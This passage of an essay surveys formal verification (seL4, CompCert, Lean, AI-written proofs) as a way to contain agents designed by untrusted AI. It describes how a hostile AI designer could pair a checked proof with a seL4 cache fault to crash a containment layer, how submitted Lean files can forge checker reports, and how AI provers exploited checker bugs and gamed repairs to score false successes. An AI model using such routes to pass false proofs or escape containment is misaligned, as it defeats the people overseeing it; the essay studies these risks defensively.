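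A kernel that meets its specification might still fail to protect its users if the specification allows one program to interfere with another. Klein and colleagues therefore proved that seL4 can enforce a security policy. The policy is a graph of the authority each component has over the others, such as permission to write to their memory or send them messages.

Suppose one component runs the purchasing agent and another holds the family's card details. The *integrity* theorem guarantees that the agent can change the other component only in ways the policy allows, whatever code it runs and whatever system calls it makes. A companion theorem guarantees that the agent can't acquire more authority than the policy gives it. Both theorems require a sensible policy, for example one in which the agent doesn't start with complete control over another component or with permission to pass on its own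 authority.

*Confidentiality* is harder to define, because a single run isn't enough to tell whether a program has obtained a secret. The theorem therefore compares two runs that differ only in the secret, here the card number. If the policy forbids information from flowing to the agent, everything the agent can observe must be the same in both runs. The proof originally came with severe restrictions, including that devices could not access memory directly and that the kernel delivered no interrupts from devices (NICTA, 2013).

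The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months and 10,500 lines, because Klein and colleagues could reason about the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the code. Extending all the proofs to newer processors has taken much longer. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips in August 2026.

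On a single machine, these theorems can do much to ensure that an agent acts only through its containment layer.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, says the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, including libraries and some tool-generated proofs, or roughly 23 lines for every line of C in the kernel.

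| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools, libraries and other research that later proofs can reuse | 9 |
| The proof of seL4 itself | 11 |
| Estimate for proving a similar new kernel | 6 |

The seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take eight person-years, including the proof, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary software of that size. They compared their costs with those of a demanding security certification, which would provide much less assurance and, by a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, would cost $87 million for seL4.

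Most of the effort in verifying seL4 went into understanding why the kernel works. The proof connecting the abstract specification to the executable one took eight person-years, and 80 percent of that was spent on invariants. The proof connecting the executable specification to the C code took less than three person-years.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Many were simple mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that there was no interrupt, but one part of the code tested for a different value.

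Later changes to seL4 took very different amounts of work. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another feature, for replying to messages efficiently, changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. Someone who asks an AI for repeated improvements to a proved agent could face the same problem, although AI systems can now do much of the proof work.

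### What the proof still assumes

The list of assumptions below follows the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | Position today |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the kernel correctly | Removed where people can verify the machine code |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | Remains |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel correctly | Remains |
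| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly | Remains |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Remains |
| No device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly | Remains, so people must leave out such devices or verify their drivers |
| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | Remains, for confidentiality only |

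The proof also leaves a gap around the kernel's use of its own memory. The processor translates memory addresses for the kernel as well as for user programs, which could in principle change what the kernel reads. The proof includes conditions meant to prevent this, but people have to trust that the team thought of all the conditions needed.

The assumption about secrets is known to be false. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, gives the standard example. When one program uses part of the memory, it changes what the processor keeps in its fast cache. Another program can then notice that its own accesses have slowed and infer which memory the first one used. The programs exchange no messages, and the formal model has no clock that would reveal the leak. Researchers are trying to prove that seL4 can close such channels, but Sison (2026) reports that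 some channels could not be closed on some common processors, because the chips had no way to clear or switch off the features responsible.

The proofs also cover only certain versions of the kernel. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that they apply only to a single processor core. A version for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks got its proof of correctness in mid-2026, so far only for RISC-V processors.

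### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, described in *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer so that seL4 separated the important software from less trusted parts, such as a Linux system that ran the camera.

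The attackers, known as a red team, started with full control of the camera's Linux system. They had six weeks to break into the rest of the helicopter from there and failed. They could crash the Linux system, but this didn't affect the flight.

This is a good test of isolation because the red team didn't have to break in first. A containment layer faces a similar situation, with an enemy already running inside one component. But the team was small and had only a few weeks, so its failure doesn't show that a more capable attacker would have failed too. Heiser reports that nobody compromised a drone protected by seL4 in a public contest at the DEF CON security conference in 2021, but the same caution applies to that result.

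### Faults in seL4 in 2025 and 2026

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation runs hundreds of tests for every code change, and these tests, along with years of use, have revealed defects in every class of unverified kernel code.

Several serious security faults in seL4 came to light recently. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (November 2025) fixed a crash that affected only unverified versions for x86 processors. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed three more security faults. One of them, which also affected only unverified x86 versions, let a malicious guest system run its own code with the kernel's full privileges if the program managing it helped.

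The other two also affected verified versions. The more serious one could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems. A program with enough authority could do the following:

1. Make a page of memory available at some address, using a table that the processor needs to find it.
2. Remove the table but keep the permission to use the page, which is now out of date.
3. Use that permission to ask the kernel to clear the page from the processor's cache.

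The kernel didn't check whether the page was still available. The processor then reported an error while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed.

This could happen despite the proof that the kernel never crashes, because the proof assumed that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. That is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. It didn't, so the assumption was false even though the theorem wasn't. The fault had been in every earlier version. The other fault was similar but less serious. The proof assumed that switching between certain privileged threads worked, but the kernel failed to protect the contents of one register during those switches.

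The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of these areas, including code in verified versions that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert has a similar record. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at the French research institute Inria, and Leroy (2009) gives an overview in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*. Its main theorem is called *semantic preservation*. Suppose the compiler accepts a source program S and produces machine-level code C. If S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, then

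every observable behaviour of C is also a possible behaviour of S.

The observable behaviour includes whether the program finishes and its sequence of inputs and outputs. It doesn't include how the program stores its data or how long it takes. Here is a small example:

```
int left  = 100 - 75;
int price = 30;
if (price <= left)
    pay(price);
report(left);
```

This program reports 25 and pays nothing. A good compiler can determine in advance that the test will fail, remove both variables and the payment, and keep only a call to report(25). The machine code looks very different but has the same observable behaviour, so the theorem allows it. A compiler that reversed the comparison would produce code that pays 30 dollars, which the original program never does, so that compiler couldn't satisfy the theorem.

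The theorem refers to a *possible* behaviour because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler. In the expression `f() + g()`, the compiler may put either call first. If the two functions print different text, the source program has two possible outputs, and the compiled program has to produce only one of them.

CompCert's theorem has two important limits. If the source program reads past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined and the theorem guarantees nothing about the result. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether CompCert is useful. It is useful in practice, and Leroy found that the code it produced ran only about 12 percent slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC with normal optimisation.

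CompCert's formal development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq (now called Rocq). Roughly three-quarters of those lines were proof, and the rest defined the languages and the compiler. This was far less work than seL4, perhaps because compilers translate programs in separate steps. Leroy could prove each step on its own and chain the results together, while the parts of a kernel all share the same memory.

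CompCert also contains a small version of a proof requirement. One step of compilation decides which of the program's values to keep in the processor's few registers. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, so an unverified program looks for one and a verified program checks it.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested CompCert's guarantee in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A random program will usually do something that the C standard leaves undefined, and then no compiler's output counts as wrong. Csmith avoids this by analysing each program as it generates it and adding run-time checks, for example to prevent division by zero.

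Every program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and settings, ran the results and compared the checksums. They didn't need to know the correct checksum in advance, because if one differed from the others, the compiler responsible had almost certainly made a mistake.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major compiler. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

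The wrong-code bugs found in early versions of CompCert were in parts that Leroy and colleagues hadn't verified, such as the front end that reads the source text. Another bug came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the fact that an instruction for reserving memory has room for only a 16-bit number, so CompCert produced invalid instructions for programs that needed a lot of memory. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the mistake.

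Yang and colleagues, as quoted by the seL4 Foundation, found none of the bugs in CompCert's middle stages that they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had turned up no wrong-code errors in the version then under development. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because Csmith tested all the compilers the same way. Still, the test programs were random, not chosen by an intelligent opponent, so the search could have missed a fault that only a very unusual program would trigger.

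### Three verified distributed systems

seL4 and CompCert are unusually mature. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked at newer research systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep data consistent across several computers, and their makers had proved that they do so correctly. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs:

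| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and file system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is where distributed systems are notoriously easy to get wrong.

Most of the connecting code was based on false assumptions about the rest of the computer. Chapar relied on the network never delivering the same packet twice, but the network it used can deliver duplicates, which could make the stored data inconsistent. When Verdi failed to open its saved data after a restart, it could start as if no data existed.

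The specification bugs were omissions. IronFleet's servers were supposed to carry out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this, so the verifier would have accepted a server that carried out the same request twice. A purchasing agent with that bug could pay twice. One of the tool bugs was more alarming because IronFleet's build program could report success after something had interrupted the verification.

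Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The assumptions were a small enough target for ordinary testing to work well, at least against accidental mistakes.

### A larger agent and a dishonest designer

An agent that does useful work would probably be much larger than seL4, even without counting a neural network. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) studied 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects and found that the length of a proof rises with the square of the length of the statement. Their earlier work had found that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof.

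If the same rule applied to whole systems, an agent with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need about a hundred times as much proof, or 1,100 person-years at the 2009 rate. The rule comes from individual lemmas, so this is only a rough guide. Heiser points out that dividing a system into modules should help. Ten modules, each with a specification as long as seL4's, would need only ten times as much proof as seL4, plus some for the connections between them. The seL4 researchers are building an operating system called LionsOS this way. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and seL4 isolates them so that automatic tools can verify each one separately.

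seL4's designers kept the kernel small by moving difficult decisions out of it. For instance, user programs decide how to allocate memory, so the team only had to prove that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly. Not every agent can be divided this way. An agent's value lies mainly in its decisions, and somebody has to specify what makes them acceptable.

AI systems now write proofs much faster than people did in 2009, so cost may not be the main obstacle for long. The faults in seL4 and CompCert are a bigger concern, because they occurred even though the makers were honest. Klein and colleagues wanted to find their own mistakes and published their assumptions, and seL4's programmers rearranged code to make it easier to verify. A false assumption about caches still survived for years.

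If a hostile designer had discovered the cache fault first, it could have submitted an agent that removes a table and then clears the page from the cache, along with a valid proof that the agent never stops the containment layer from working. The proof checker would have accepted the design because clearing the cache is harmless in the formal model, but on the real machine the agent could have crashed the kernel and the containment layer with it.

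People can make this harder by giving agents less authority. The agent couldn't have carried out this attack in either of the two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4, because neither gives its components the necessary permissions. People can also concentrate their own search on the parts a proof doesn't protect. For seL4 on Arm, these include about 1,500 lines of boot and assembly code, the hardware, and the kernel's use of the hardware. That is much less to examine than a conventional operating system with tens of millions of lines, and people can do it before they accept any design from the AI.

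## How far AI-written proofs lower the cost

The proofs of seL4 took about 20 person-years, or half a person-day for every line of C in the kernel. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that engineers rarely verify their software because proofs take so much work. For most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users rather than developers bear the cost of the bugs. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, but predicted that AI would make verification vastly cheaper and bring it into the mainstream. Language models were already getting good at writing proofs with an expert's guidance, and he expected them to manage without it within a few years. Their fabrications would do little harm, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again.

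The prediction about cost came true within a year, at least for some kinds of properties. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an AI that could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By November 2026, Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic describes the human mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions. It is harder to judge whether verification has become mainstream. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* names four companies that offer AI-based verification, which suggests a growing market but not that ordinary engineers now prove their code.

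Kleppmann's comparison of costs may also give a different result for an agent that an untrusted AI has designed. One hidden fault in such an agent could do far more damage than a typical software bug, so a proof might have been worth its cost even before AI lowered it. At seL4's rate, proving a containment layer of 5,000 lines would take roughly a dozen person-years, which a large AI company could easily afford. The old cost was a much stronger objection to proofs of large programs and of programs that change every week.

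### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried to verify ordinary software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each library, developers had already written at least one *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Anthropic and Theorem used these harnesses as specifications, requiring that the program not crash whatever bytes the harness receives.

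This can establish more than it may seem to. A harness for the purchasing agent could look like this:

```
turn the input bytes into a list of offers
run the purchasing agent on the list
add up the prices of everything it bought
if the total is more than B, crash
```

A fuzzer would try millions of lists, while a proof that the harness never crashes covers every list the input can encode, so it also proves that the spending limit holds. Many real harnesses include tests of this kind, such as checking that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

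Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something else the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines the program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
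3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

The repairs give the AI a way to cheat, because it is very easy to prove that a program that does nothing won't crash. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged repairs for auditing. An AI that designs a whole agent has more room to cheat this way, since there is no original program to compare its work with.

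The project covered 239 harnesses and produced 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. People could not have written this much by hand at a reasonable price.

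Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. One was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its memory. In one case, Claude went well beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

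### What a no-crash theorem covers

Each theorem applies to every input smaller than 64 MB. It guarantees that the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed test, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. A program can't satisfy the theorem by running forever, as it could with a Hoare triple. The size limit is a setting that anyone can raise by generating a new theorem and having the AI prove it.

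The models cover only programs that run one thread at a time and contain all their code in one file. But most people, as Anthropic acknowledges, use these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, in programs that load a shared copy of glibc, the usual C library on Linux, at run time. So the theorems are about versions of the libraries that few people use, although a bug in the source code will often affect the other versions too.

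A harness also tests only one way of using a library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens some data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. But the library checks the size of each request against the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. The theorem is true, but if a program uses the library correctly to read 40 bytes out of 64 and then another 40, the second read starts at byte 40 and continues 16 bytes past the end.

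Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls, so that one proof covers every program that follows the library's rules. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. Theorems about these harnesses are harder to prove, because the prover must reason about sequences of any length and about the state the library keeps between calls. The existing proofs therefore cost little partly because some of their theorems require little.

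### An operating system kernel in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like system that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modify in their courses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified its kernel with Claude Code. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, and was not designed to be easy to verify.

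The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. With two authors, that is probably about half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the seL4 proof, excluding work on its reusable tools. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for every line of the xv6 kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The xv6 figure includes proofs about a few small programs that run on the kernel. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

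The xv6 theorem covers more than the original seL4 proof did in several ways. It includes the boot code, the assembly code, the hardware that translates memory addresses, devices that access memory directly, and several processor cores running at once. It also allows for the power failing at any moment. As a result, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved this about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

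But the theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, and it doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. seL4 has a proof of confidentiality, so the half person-year of work did not prove everything that people have proved about seL4. The two researchers also laid out the overall plan in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote the AI instructions about three times as long as their paper. Both are experts, and someone with less experience might have needed much longer.

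### An x86 program from start to finish

x86 processors are much harder to model than RISC-V ones. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started working on them in mid-September 2026, using AI models with expert guidance. About six weeks later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that uses glibc.

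Even a very simple program of this kind runs a lot of code. Before the programmer's own code begins, glibc sets up memory and chooses the fastest version of each routine for the processor. The routine it chose for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the simpler C library in Anthropic and Theorem's project does the same job on RISC-V with 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Reasoning at this level is extremely tedious for people, but an AI can do a lot of such work quickly.

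The theorem states that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, though the theorem limits what the program can print before that happens. Zellic and V12 assumed that:

- the processor is the same model as the one in their test machine;
- the kernel never refuses a request for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it;
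- the helper code that Linux normally loads into each program is the version on their test system, or absent.

An honest developer could accept most of these assumptions for a first result. Someone who receives a design from a hostile AI would have to make sure that each assumption is true on the machine that will run the program, because the AI may know exactly what the program does on a different processor.

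Proofs about machine code are so long partly because they include everything the program executes. A proof about source code can be much shorter, but it leaves out the software the program relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every Lean program depends on. A proof about the compiled program would have had to deal with that code. If AI makes long proofs much less work, people can include it.

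### The proofs about Signal

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code proved that part of the messaging app Signal keeps conversations secure, a property much harder to state than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a group of AI agents, in which one writes specifications in Lean with human guidance and others look for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved.

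The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean about unmodified code from libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The theorems cover the handshake, in which two devices agree on their first secret key, and the method they use to keep replacing their keys afterwards. They establish four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy*: an attacker can't learn the first key.
- *Authentication*: each device is really communicating with the one it expects.
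- *Forward secrecy*: an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged new keys.

Some of the proofs are symbolic and treat encryption and similar operations as perfect. Others are computational and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. All of them depend on a formal model of the Arm processor. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library.

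To test whether the system would detect real faults, DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Two known bugs are a small test, but the result shows that the specification was strict enough to exclude them.

The Signal work also supports Omohundro's idea of proving that a system resists a whole class of attackers. Schock reports that the work took four weeks and would have taken an expert team years. If an AI tried to steal keys or read private messages, a proof like this would rule out attacks covered by the proof's model, including ones no human has thought of.

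### What the receiver still has to pay for

Checking a proof took milliseconds for the packet filters of 1996, but the longest AI-written proofs need much more.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recalls putting the files in a sandbox, because code from an AI could in theory delete everything on his computer. When he tried to compile them, he quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

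A machine of that size is a minor expense for anyone who is about to run a powerful agent. But under a proof requirement, the receiver needs its own computer, because a dishonest producer could alter one it lent to report success whether or not the proof is valid. The receiver also has to protect its computer from the files it is checking.

Producers have little reason to keep their proofs short. About 7 percent of the lines in the Fermat proof, not counting boilerplate, came from failed early attempts. A receiver could reject any proof that exceeds a set length or checking time. This might exclude some good designs, but an AI that can write millions of lines can probably shorten them.

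Dividing a proof into parts also makes it easier to check. The agents that wrote the Fermat proof used a platform that kept each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. This made compiling faster and less demanding, because when a proof relies on an earlier theorem, the checker needs only that theorem's statement. The 180 million lines from Anthropic and Theorem are also easier to handle than a single proof of that length would be, because they consist of many separate proofs about separate programs.

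Proof costs recur with each update because a proof about machine code applies to one exact sequence of bytes. Even a small repair requires a new theorem and a new check. An AI can now do most of the proof work that made some small changes to seL4 so expensive, but the computing still costs money. Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation among the improvements still needed, along with the reuse of proofs about code that several programs share.

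People also have to read whatever the checker can't judge. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times as many lines as seL4 has in C. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, and the processor model can be reused for other programs, but it is still a lot to read carefully. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), a project on another compression library, AI agents could suggest changes to the specifications, but a person had to approve each one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

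### From crashes to conduct

Cost no longer justifies exempting an ordinary program of modest size from a proof that it never crashes. Such a proof is useful for an agent's containment layer, where a hostile agent could exploit a memory error to escape. The proof should also cost less for new code, which a designer can write with the proof in mind, than for the libraries in these projects.

The absence of crashes is unusually easy to specify, though, because everyone agrees on what a crash is and nobody has to know what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, which rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a purchasing agent never crashes could be valid even if the agent always chooses the seller who pays its designer a commission.

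Some of the projects proved more than this, but they started from existing definitions. zlib has a published standard, and cryptographers had spent decades working out what it means for a conversation to be secure. Nobody has a similar definition of an agent that pursues the right goals or treats people honestly. None of these projects tried to prove anything about an agent's goals or conduct, so their low costs don't show what such a proof would cost, or whether anyone could state the theorem.

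The xv6 proof comes closest to the problem of running an untrusted agent. Its theorem covers any program that a user starts inside a sandbox, including one that nobody has verified. The program can print anything on the screen until someone restarts the machine, but it can't damage the kernel or change any files except those it was given access to at the start. An AI helped prove this in months. Like a verified containment layer, though, the sandbox doesn't protect against an agent that persuades people to act for it.

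## Whether a proof checker withstands a capable designer

The case for accepting any design with a checked proof depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. But every real checker is a program that somebody wrote, so it may have bugs. In July 2026, the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, accepted a false proof that a person had produced with help from AI.

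If a checker accepts even one proof of *False*, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true, a designer can use it to "prove" anything about any design, because every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, the faulty purchasing agent, which tested only whether it had spent less than B, could have an accepted proof that it never exceeds its limit.

### Why only the kernel should need to be right

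Most of a proof assistant helps people build proofs. A Lean user can write a short command that starts a search for a proof. Lean's *elaborator* carries out the search and writes the result as a *proof term*, a complete proof in a much plainer language. Lean's kernel then checks the term, so people don't have to trust the search, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains.

This division deals well with honest mistakes, but a hostile designer can do more than submit a bad proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it and can change how Lean does so. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests how many mathematical conjectures language models can prove, notes that such code can also add statements to Lean's records without the kernel checking them.

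A submitted file can even fake the result. In the project behind *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a program read Lean's build log to find which axioms each proof used. The researchers told AI agents to attack the system, and the agents found that a submission could print a false report into the log, which led the program to accept a proof of False. The mistake was relying on text that the submitted file could write, and Lean's kernel was not at fault.

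So a receiver should run the designer's code only in a sandbox and take only the proof terms out of it, which a fresh copy of the kernel can check in a separate process. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for possibly dishonest proofs, works this way. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a small example in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. The receiver's file states that 37 is less than a number called "large", but leaves the value of "large" and the proof blank. The designer fills in 38 and a proof. Comparator checks the result against the receiver's file, so the designer can't replace 37 with something easier.

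### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Lean's developers had already fixed one kernel fault that month. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious file could use it to prove False, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks existed. The fault didn't affect people who used Comparator.

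On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel rewrites certain complicated data types into a simpler form before checking them. Part of the definition could drop out during the rewriting, and the kernel then never checked it. Ordinary files didn't trigger the fault because the elaborator does check that part, so an attacker had to bypass the elaborator and send the definition straight to the kernel.

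The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version that lacked an unrelated check. The skipped part contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, so the proof passed both kernels. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault separately, and a current copy would have rejected the proof.

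On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. According to Lean's notes for that release, the attack worked even through Comparator.

Nobody knows for certain why one proof combined two faults that had come to light within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find bugs of this kind.

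Some people wanted Lean to restrict what submitted files can do, so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly, without using the elaborator, so the kernel has to reject bad input even if no legitimate tool would create it.

### The search for further faults

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to examine Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes. Again, an attacker could reach these only by bypassing the elaborator. Nanoda caught all of them, and Lean's developers fixed them.

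A second postmortem followed on 24 August, after a wider hunt for soundness bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, refers to both postmortems and writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including its kernel. Lean's 14 September release fixed three soundness issues that people had found by attacking the system with AI, and added more defensive checks.

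Another fault lay outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 for code review. For one extreme input, the logical definition of a text-handling routine gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean has an optional command that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence in a proof. Ilunga used that command to derive a contradiction from the mismatch and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A receiver could easily have rejected this proof, because Lean listed the extra axiom that the command had introduced.

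### Whether AI systems use such faults unasked

In all these cases, people were looking for faults or had asked an AI to help. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, and dismisses apparent examples as publicity stunts.

There is some evidence from AI systems trained to write proofs that a proof checker may not withstand a capable designer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three proofs claimed by one such system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that relied on a bug in the software around the kernel in an older version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) measured the bug's effect on a larger scale. In one experiment, an AI prover seemed to solve 18 of 659 problems, but 8 of the proofs depended on an unproved step. A search method meant to find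 proofs more efficiently produced 11 more of these false successes with the same budget. Two other provers produced none.

These systems may not have intended to deceive anyone. Training rewards proofs that pass, so it also rewards exploiting a bug that lets bad proofs pass. Breitner may still be right about the kernel, since checking the axioms was enough to expose these proofs. But the results suggest that an AI designer can submit a false proof without being hostile, and that searching harder can make false proofs more common.

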